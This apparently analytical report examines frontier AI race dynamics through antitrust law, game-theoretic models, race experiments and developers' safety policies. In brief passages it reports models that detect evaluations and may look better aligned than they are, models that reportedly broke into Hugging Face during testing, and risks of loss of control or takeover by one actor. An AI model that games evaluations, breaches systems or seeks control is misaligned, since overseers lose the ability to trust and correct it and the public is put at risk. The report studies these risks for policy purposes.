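Antitrust law treats limits set by statute very differently from limits that competitors agree on privately. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that companies may campaign together for a law even if they want it to hurt their competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development and then obey that limit, but they would risk antitrust liability if they agreed on the same limit privately.

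In *Standards Ownership and Competition Policy* (2007), the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp argues that courts are poorly equipped to judge whether a technical standard is good, so in antitrust cases they should concentrate on whether it harms competition. He also argues that courts should generally reject antitrust challenges to a standard if the government played a substantial part in setting it.

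A public rule also has political advantages. Legislators can hear from small developers and customers, anyone can read the terms, and courts can review the agency's actions. But these safeguards do not rule out regulatory capture, and a badly designed law may be harder to remove than a cartel because nobody can bring an antitrust suit against Congress.

Lawmakers can reduce the cost to small companies by exempting them. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, applied its heaviest duties to developers that had more than $500 million in annual revenue and had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Amodei wants to strengthen such laws. The revenue test protects ordinary start-ups, but it could miss a company with rich investors and no sales. A threshold based on spending on frontier research would cover such a company.

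Some rules would also help the leading developer less than critics suggest. A capability threshold would restrict the leader first, while requiring years of paperwork before a company could start training would mostly hurt newcomers. It therefore makes sense to judge each proposal by which companies it would restrict, whatever its sponsors intend.

### Designs that keep developers separate

The main ways of setting a limit differ in how much the developers have to coordinate.

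| Design | Who sets the limit | Position under American antitrust law | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate promises | Each company for itself | Generally lawful if companies decide alone | One company can fall behind by keeping its promise |
| Private agreement | The developers together | Possibly illegal per se | Developers can collude |
| Agreement with an exemption | The developers, within terms set by Congress | Lawful within those terms | Collusion, unless officials supervise |
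| Agreement under the Defense Production Act | The developers, with government approval | Members have a defence against antitrust claims | Depends on the president's support |
| Law enforced by an agency | Congress or the agency | Companies may obey it | The agency gains power over every developer |

Existing law allows a supervised agreement. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a statute for mobilising industry, lets companies cooperate on national defence under a plan that the government approves. The attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the plan's purpose. Using Section 708 could be faster than passing a new law, but someone would have to argue that slowing AI helps national defence. The Trump administration seems unlikely to make that argument, given its response to the companies' request for an exemption.

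A private standards body is another option, though dominant companies can misuse it. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel tubing for electrical wires had filled a standards meeting with new members to vote down a plastic rival. Many local governments routinely turned the body's standards into law, but the Supreme Court refused to treat the scheme as lobbying exempt from antitrust law. An AI standards body would need voters who did not work for the leading developers. Nvidia should not have a deciding vote either, since it sells chips to many of the companies the standards would bind.

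A law that each developer has to obey separately is probably the best of these designs for reducing single-actor risk. It limits all of them without requiring their executives to negotiate with one another. Each company could submit its training plans to the agency in confidence, and the agency could publish its decisions without revealing those plans to competitors. The law could also bar evaluators who worked inside one company from joining another for a period, or from inspecting both at once.

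The law should also specify the results developers must achieve, not their methods. If it required every company to monitor its models with the same software, one flaw in that software could cause a correlated failure, in which monitoring fails at several companies in the same way at the same time. If the law instead required each company to detect a given share of attempted sabotage, the companies could build different monitors. The agency would need more expertise to compare the results, but the companies would remain more useful as checks on one another.

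A newcomer also needs a way to reach the frontier. The agency could publish the tests for each capability threshold and decide within a fixed time, so that a new developer knows what it has to achieve. It should not divide a quota of training runs among the existing companies, because that would protect those companies from competition. A state that delegated these decisions to a board of developers could also face an antitrust challenge. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state board controlled by practising dentists had tried to stop other businesses from whitening teeth. The Supreme Court held that the board had no antitrust immunity because the state had not actively supervised it.

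## Whether more developers means less care: the formal models

The main argument for a common rule is that developers take less care when they compete. Researchers have examined this claim with game-theoretic models, in which each developer chooses whatever gives it the best outcome, given what the others do. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. Researchers can use these models to work out which assumptions lead to a race to the bottom, and how much one more developer would matter if those assumptions were true, but not to establish how real companies behave.

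### The original model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and μ, and chooses how many safety precautions to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The team with the highest skill minus precautions finishes first. If the winner took 0.7 of the precautions, its AI has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and teams gain little by taking fewer precautions. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, if they do not mind who wins, to 1, if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

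If nobody knows how skilled any team is, the chance of disaster with n teams is

1 − μ/(en),

or zero if μ is at least as large as en. With μ and e both equal to 1, it is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five. A lone team has nobody to beat, so it would take every precaution. Extra teams add danger because skipping a precaution improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but does harm only if the team wins, which is less likely in a crowded race.

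More teams can also make the race safer. Suppose each team knows its own skill but not its rivals', with μ = 5 and e = 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against four others. If skill matters less (μ = 1), adding teams increases the danger again.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

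*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide their resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. If the same total is split among more firms, the industry devotes more of it to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it arrives.

This describes a merger decision well. If two developers merge, they pool their chips and researchers, whereas if they stay separate, each has to decide how much of its smaller stock to devote to safety.

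The model also has a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is smaller than this, but in larger markets they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article from the authors' school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. This could explain why some executives warn of disaster while spending billions on the technology, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

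Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms have enough to invest in both speed and safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A law that used public money to maintain two or three developers, rather than ten, would fit this suggestion.

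*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) found that subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, but that subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can be harmful. A large enough subsidy improves safety partly by discouraging other developers from competing. Discouraging competition would defeat the purpose of a plurality requirement, which pays for a second developer to keep the two close together.

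Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see a role for a cautious public project. In their model, if one developer convincingly commits to going slowly, its rivals slow down too. A government that had to add a developer could therefore add one with no commercial reason to hurry.

### How much delay a developer will accept

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race between developers quantitatively. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and each developer chooses a fixed share for capability research.

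In Gan's model, a catastrophic failure or loss of control destroys the value of every developer, whichever one causes it. The danger grows with capability and shrinks as safety knowledge accumulates. A slower developer knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. In the main case, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra time, so delay reduces the total risk.

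The model's central figures are assumptions. Gan takes them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies at full speed finish the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan then assumes that full speed means spending half of all computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of competition at the level that would make three developers choose that share. The 75 percent risk with three developers is therefore an input, and the model estimates how that risk would change if there were more or fewer developers, or if they had to obey a common rule.

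Suppose there are N developers, and let V be the hazard that would be saved if they all finished a month later. (Hazard is risk that adds up over time. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year amounts to about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.) One developer that considers delaying alone compares three amounts:

- It saves only V/N, because its own models cause only one Nth of the hazard.
- It loses r, the monthly rate at which it discounts future income.
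- It loses k(N − 1)p/N because it is less likely to win the commercial prize for leading the industry. Here k measures how far speed decides who wins, and p is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

It accepts the delay only if the saving is larger than the two losses together. Multiplying everything by N gives the condition

V > Nr + k(N − 1)p.

If a common rule delays every developer, the industry loses only r, because one of them still wins the prize. The industry as a whole should therefore accept a month's delay whenever V is greater than r.

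In Gan's main case, r is 0.25 percent a month and k is 7.5 percent, so a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. With three developers, the prize makes up half the industry's value. Each developer then refuses a month's delay unless the delay would avert a hazard of more than 8.3 percent, which is 33 times the threshold for the industry as a whole.

| Arrangement | Hazard a month's delay must save | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
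|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | set by the limit | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 10.6% or more | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in the top row cuts capability research to less than a thousandth of all computing power. AI still advances only because the developers' computing power doubles every six months, reaching nearly 3,000 times its starting level by the end of the 69 months. No government is considering a rule this strict. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is probably closer to the second row, where the chance of catastrophe is still 47 percent.

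### What drives the race in Gan's model

In Gan's model, competition raises the risk of catastrophe because developers want the prize and because each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. With three developers, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. It would fall to 12 percent if speed had no effect on who won the prize, and to 33 percent if developers still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger it caused. The two causes reinforce each other, so the share of the risk that Gan attributes to the prize depends on which cause is removed first. Averaged over the two orders, that share is 65 percent.

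This suggests that a law could reduce the danger without reducing the number of developers, by making it less valuable to finish first. If speed were half as decisive (k were halved), the chance of catastrophe with three developers would be 49 percent, slightly lower than with two developers in the main case. Rules that helped customers switch to a later model might have this effect. So might Hadshar and Davidson's proposal that the leader sell its rivals access to models close to its best.

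Gan also ran the model with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Three developers would then accept a month's delay if it avoided a hazard of 1.7 percent, and a common rule would reduce the chance of catastrophe to just under 4 percent. The benefit of the rule falls from 69 percentage points to 21. The prize also matters less, explaining on average 44 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule.

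The calibration fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because impatience would then make developers spend more than half their computing power on capability research, even with no prize for speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but expects the right figure for the model to be higher because those estimates are not specifically about a full-speed takeoff.

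The main version of the model may understate the danger of adding developers. It assumes that five developers together are no more dangerous than one moving at the same speed, so extra developers add risk only by making everyone hurry. But each developer has its own models, any of which might escape control. Gan also tried a variant in which every developer adds a fixed amount of hazard. In this variant, the pressure from the prize is greatest with three developers and then weakens, so with four or five, each may move more slowly. Total risk still rises with each developer added, from one to five.

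One careful developer makes a limited difference. If one of three developers slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut their capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a single developer's commitment. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small enough, rivals speed up slightly when one developer slows down a little.

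Gan concludes that the White House accord, which covers safety checks but not speed, would not slow the race. Audits could still push companies to do more safety research. If every developer used 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall further, but developers would respond to the lower risk by raising capability research to 75 percent of their computing power, leaving none for customers. If they devoted the same share to safety under a common rule, the chance would be about 4 percent.

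Developers would also slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, which Gan calls the ideal form of open source. Nobody could then get ahead, and each developer's research would advance the whole industry, so each would take the full danger into account. Publishing would also prevent one developer from overpowering the rest. But Gan leaves out the main objection, which is that foreign rivals or criminals could use the findings. A company that published late or kept some research private would also regain a reason to hurry.

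Two simplifications in Gan's model probably affect these results a great deal. Developers earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, so the model omits the income a company might lose by selling an unsafe or outdated product. Developers also cannot change their speed in response to a rival's actions.

### When two firms race and when they hold back

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a constant rate g, a fraction of a firm's top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. If that firm goes beyond this limit, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the risk stays the same or grows as the firm gets further ahead. A firm's profits grow at rate a as its own capability increases and shrink at a lower rate b as its rival's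 capability increases.

The firms can either race at top speed or pace themselves, which means advancing only as fast as safety research does. Their choice depends on the effective hazard, a single figure for how much danger racing would create:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(a − b), they race, and no equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study keeps them pacing permanently.
- If it is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, racing and pacing are both possible.
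- If it is above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

The upper limit reflects what a firm loses by slowing down alone. If it drops from top speed to the pace of safety research, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)a. When the hazard is greater than that, the firm can do better by slowing down, even against a rival that always races. The lower limit is smaller because a firm loses less if its rival slows down too.

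For example, with a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at 90 percent of a firm's top speed, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because firms give up less by pacing.

Between the limits, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Both would earn more if both paced, but a firm that slows down alone may lose its lead. Even with modest penalties, a common rule could help by giving each firm a reason to expect the other to slow down. Firms might also settle into pacing by watching one another, which would carry less antitrust risk than a private agreement.

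In the pacing equilibrium, a leader may wait for its rival to catch up, and then both advance together. This would leave two developers at the same level, which is the aim of a plurality requirement. But if safety research is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their best models. If a rival learns of a new model only when it is released, a firm that secretly starts racing can build up a lead before the rival reacts. When the hazard is low, pacing fails however short the delay before the rival finds out. At intermediate hazards, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough, and at high enough hazards it can survive any delay. In the example above with a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the longest delay that pacing can survive is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6.

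This concern is practical because Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside each company could shorten the delay, and Amodei's plan might do the same. Armstrong and colleagues instead found that more information can increase the risk. With two hostile teams and μ at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if everyone knows how skilled both teams are. In their model, teams choose their precautions only once, so a team can use what it learns about a rival to decide how much risk to take, but cannot punish the rival later for breaking a promise. Real developers can react, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer model is probably the better guide for a law that includes continuing inspections.

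Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms. More firms would probably make restraint harder, since each would have to watch several others and any of them could start a race. The firms in the model also know how large the hazard is. If real executives underestimate it, they may race when they would be better off pacing.

### When competition pays for safety

Safety is partly a matter of product quality, which customers will pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this point about frontier AI and predicts that fierce competition will lead to considerable investment in preventing many types of accident.

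*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one AI provider sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, that agency's reputation suffers. The provider and the agencies can both pay for extra safety training.

Tsoy finds that the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. Under Tsoy's formulas, a safer model is worth

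(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

times as much to a competing business as to the industry as a whole, where m is the number of businesses and γ runs from 0 to 1 as their products become more alike. If γ is 0.5, that is about 1.3 times as much with two businesses and 2.3 times with five. In Gan's model developers hurry in order to take the prize from one another, but Tsoy's businesses improve their safety for much the same reason.

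Adding more businesses does not always increase safety, because each one earns less as their number grows and so has less reason to invest. Each still spends more than would maximize the industry's profits.

The result is also less encouraging for frontier developers, which are in the provider's position. The provider may spend too little on safety because it must bargain over its fees and receives only part of the value its safety work creates. Tsoy expects the number of providers not to affect this. A second provider would lower the fees the agencies pay by giving them a better alternative, but it would not change how much anyone gains from a safer model.

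In Tsoy's model, several providers can survive only if customers find it costly to switch. Otherwise price competition removes their profits until only one provider is left. Easy switching would probably weaken the race for Gan's prize, but it could also bankrupt the developers that a plurality requirement is meant to preserve.

Tsoy deliberately leaves catastrophic risks out of the model, which suits accidents that happen often enough for a business to learn from and pay for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is delayed, widely spread or hard to trace. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* likewise argues that frontier companies neglect research on possible catastrophes. Competition may therefore reduce chatbots' embarrassing mistakes but do little to prevent loss of control.

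### A break-even calculation

None of these models includes the risk of control by one actor, so we can't use them to determine whether a second developer is worth having. The following calculation is only an illustration. It combines Gan's figures with simple assumptions that Gan does not make.

Suppose that control by one actor would be exactly as bad as a catastrophe, and that a second developer would prevent it completely. Let C₁ be the chance of catastrophe with one developer and C₂ the chance with two. Let S be the chance that a lone developer that avoids catastrophe ends up in control of everyone else, or enables someone else to take control. The total chance of disaster is C₁ + (1 − C₁)S with one developer and C₂ with two. The second developer is worth having if

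S > (C₂ − C₁)/(1 − C₁).

A lone developer has no rival to beat and bears all the hazard it creates. When N is 1, Gan's condition becomes V > r, the same as under a common rule, so the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent, compared with 53 percent for two developers. Adding the second developer would therefore be worthwhile only if single-actor risk exceeded about 50 percent.

| Comparison | Catastrophe with one developer | Catastrophe with several | Break-even single-actor risk |
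|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing, Gan's upper case | 6% | 53% | 50% |
| Three racing, upper case | 6% | 75% | 73% |
| Three racing, lower case | 4% | 25% | 22% |
| Two racing, upper case, if a lone developer can delay by at most 12 months | 47% | 53% | 11% |
| Several under a common rule, upper case | 6% | 6% | 0% |

If the second developer removes only half of single-actor risk, the break-even figure in the first comparison rises to 67 percent. For someone who thinks control by one actor is only half as bad as a catastrophe, the break-even figure would be 100 percent. Letting each developer add its own hazard, as in Gan's variant, makes little difference, and the figure would then be somewhere between 49 and 59 percent.

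How long the lone developer can wait matters much more. The 6 percent figure assumes that it spends almost six years on the takeoff while nobody else catches up. If foreign competition limited the delay to 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent, nearly as high as with two racing developers. A single-actor risk of about 11 percent would then be enough to justify the second developer. Since the strongest Chinese open models are only months behind, a 12-month delay seems more realistic than one lasting years.

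The lone developer might also be less patient than the companies it replaced, for example if a president wanted results before an election. If it discounted the future at 2.75 percent a month instead of 0.25 percent, Gan's figures imply a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. The break-even figure for the comparison with two patient companies would then fall to about 30 percent.

The comparison changes most if a common rule makes several developers move as slowly as a lone one would choose to. In the main version of Gan's model, they are then no more dangerous than a lone developer, so any reduction in single-actor risk is a gain. If each developer adds its own hazard, the chance of catastrophe is about 4 percent with a lone developer and about 6 percent with three under a common rule. Having three would then be worthwhile if it reduced single-actor risk by about 2 percentage points. This assumes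 that the body enforcing the rule does not itself become the single actor.

The formal models omit some considerations that favor a second developer. If its staff exposed a dangerous fault in the leader's AI model, that would reduce the risk of both catastrophe and takeover. In Gan's model, the lone developer also understands the danger perfectly, which a real one might not.

Theft of its model weights, misuse of its products and takeover attempts by its own leaders would all count against it.

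## What AI developers have done under competition and oversight

Two experiments have tested how people and AI systems choose in a simplified version of the race that the formal models describe. The leading companies' safety policies and releases since 2023 also provide evidence of how those companies have acted.

### People in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with 471 people recruited online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing one opponent to develop a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each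 one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the players split the points if they tied.

At the end of the race, the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. In a race of average length, two players who always chose safe development would expect 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe development would expect about 61 points each if the maximum was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent.

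Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in a preregistered plan that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, took somewhat more risks than the others.

The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis after these tests had failed. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead, but this effect is fragile. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move. For players who had just made an unsafe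 choice against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

Imitation was a much stronger pattern. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just made one. If companies behave similarly, one careless developer could make the others careless. A law that keeps more developers in business makes it more likely that at least one is careless. But every participant had one opponent, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful with no opponent or less careful with three.

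### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven commercial language models play the two-player game. In the first five rounds, the rate of choosing unsafe development was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for the three Gemini models. People averaged 56 percent, but varied far more from one player to the next than most of the models did.

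The wording of the prompt could matter more than anything that happened in the race. When Pham and colleagues changed their description of the company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The models may also have followed the race poorly. In a separate check, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent.

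Two of the models also played in larger groups. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily as the group grew. Each extra player also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so Pham and colleagues do not claim to have measured the effect of adding a competitor.

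Neither study can show how companies behave. Participants decide alone within two minutes and answer to no board, customers or regulator. The setback also ruins only the player who took the risk, whereas a loss of control could harm everyone.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' safety policies are more direct evidence. Each describes which capabilities the developer considers dangerous and what it will do before it trains or releases a model that has them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. Several companies' policies allow them to do less if their competitors do less.

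In April 2025, OpenAI announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this statement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows such a change only if OpenAI rigorously confirms what the rival has done, publicly acknowledges that it is adjusting its own safeguards, judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's. If every developer adopted this clause, standards could fall almost to the level of the least careful developer, but the clause would not let anyone go lower.

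Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped a commitment to pause development if safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, compares that commitment with the new approach. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and become more transparent, and the new policy does require regular public reports on risk.

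Anthropic weakened its promise because of what it expected rivals to do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, argues that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic therefore separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

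Since October 2024, a footnote to the old promise had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones and Anthropic's own contribution to the danger was small. The timing of the rewrite also suggests that the promise was becoming harder to keep. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The new policy followed two weeks later, though Anthropic may have been planning it for months.

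Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced an appendix of commitments about competitors. In the July version, they are:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. This applies only while it believes it has a significant lead.
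- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will try to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which one competitor is careless or hides what it is doing. A law that requires several developers but sets no common rule for them could easily produce such a race. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but that leaves the decision to its executives.

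Other developers have made their safeguards depend on what rivals do. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published the same month, bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a Meta model may no longer meet a threshold once a competitor has released a model with the same dangerous ability.

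### Shorter tests

Most documented cases of shortened testing involve OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported employees' complaints that the company had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. The Decoder noted that OpenAI introduced its competitor clause shortly after such reports.

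OpenAI attributed some of the time saved to automated tests, and shorter testing is not always worse. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six because the shorter schedule had forced its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. But automated tests cannot fully make up for a shorter testing period if testers need weeks of use to discover what a model can do.

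### A slowdown while rivals were close

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed development of an upcoming model, Astra, without a law requiring it to. Its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and the company separately found that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the slowdown until the company had suitable safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed in its highest risk category.

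*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, as did many other research jobs that had not met the new security standard. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which added about 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work.

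In that account, OpenAI did not invoke its competitor clause, although Anthropic was level or close behind. This would be unexpected in a simple race to the bottom. However, the slowdown followed a public embarrassment and lasted only weeks, whereas a common rule produces a slowdown of years in Gan's model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also discovered that its own models had breached real systems during testing. OpenAI may therefore have expected its main rival to be busy with similar repairs.

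OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework that had made it slow down. Most of the framework dated from 2023, and models were reaching the critical thresholds it described. A rewrite could strengthen the rules, as OpenAI says it intends, but a company that can revise its own limits as it reaches them has much more freedom than one bound by law. There is also a dispute over who applies the rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

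### When competition improves safety

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. One example is Petri, an AI system that puts another model through long, realistic scenarios and tries to provoke deception, sabotage or flattery. A second AI model then scores the result. Developers can work to improve this score, much as they do with coding benchmarks. Over 2025, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI became substantially better aligned on this measure.

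This is good evidence that alignment can improve under competition, but not that competition caused the improvement. A company without rivals might also have built Petri, and might have waited for better scores before each release. xAI, which Rinehart calls "a different story altogether", faced the same market but did not make the same progress. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which could make them look better aligned than they are. Rinehart accepts that the trend may not continue as models become more capable.

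Companies have also copied one another's safety practices. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed responsible scaling policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI with its own framework that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR's proposal. Governments helped spread the practice at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish such policies. The exceptions spread too. Similar language to Anthropic's footnote of October 2024 appeared in Google DeepMind's policy in February 2025 and OpenAI's in April.

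In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily than Claude models with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack, but that OpenAI's o3 reasoning model was generally at least as well aligned as Claude. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

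The exercise shows that rivals can find faults in each other's models, as supporters of requiring several developers assume. But both companies took part voluntarily and examined only released models, not the internal ones that matter most for the risk of control by one actor. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking its terms, which prohibit using Claude to build competing products. A law requiring regular cross-testing would have to guarantee access that neither company could withdraw during a commercial dispute.

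### What the first laws and inspections have changed

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, commits signatories to writing a similar framework and giving regulators a report on each of their riskiest models. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to show compliance with duties in the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

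The clearest result so far is more enforceable paperwork. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices meet both sets of rules. Its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law, remains separate. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a document separate from its main safety policy. If the state can fine a developer for breaking its framework, the developer has an incentive to put its more ambitious promises in a different document.

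SB 53 requires public reports only on new models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so most of the 2026 Claude models may be exempt. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a small amount compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The public knows little about the incident reports because California's first annual summary of them is not due until 2027.

A lawsuit may influence developers more than the fines. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI*, Los Angeles Times). If courts hold developers liable for such attacks, each developer will have a reason to take care regardless of what its rivals do.

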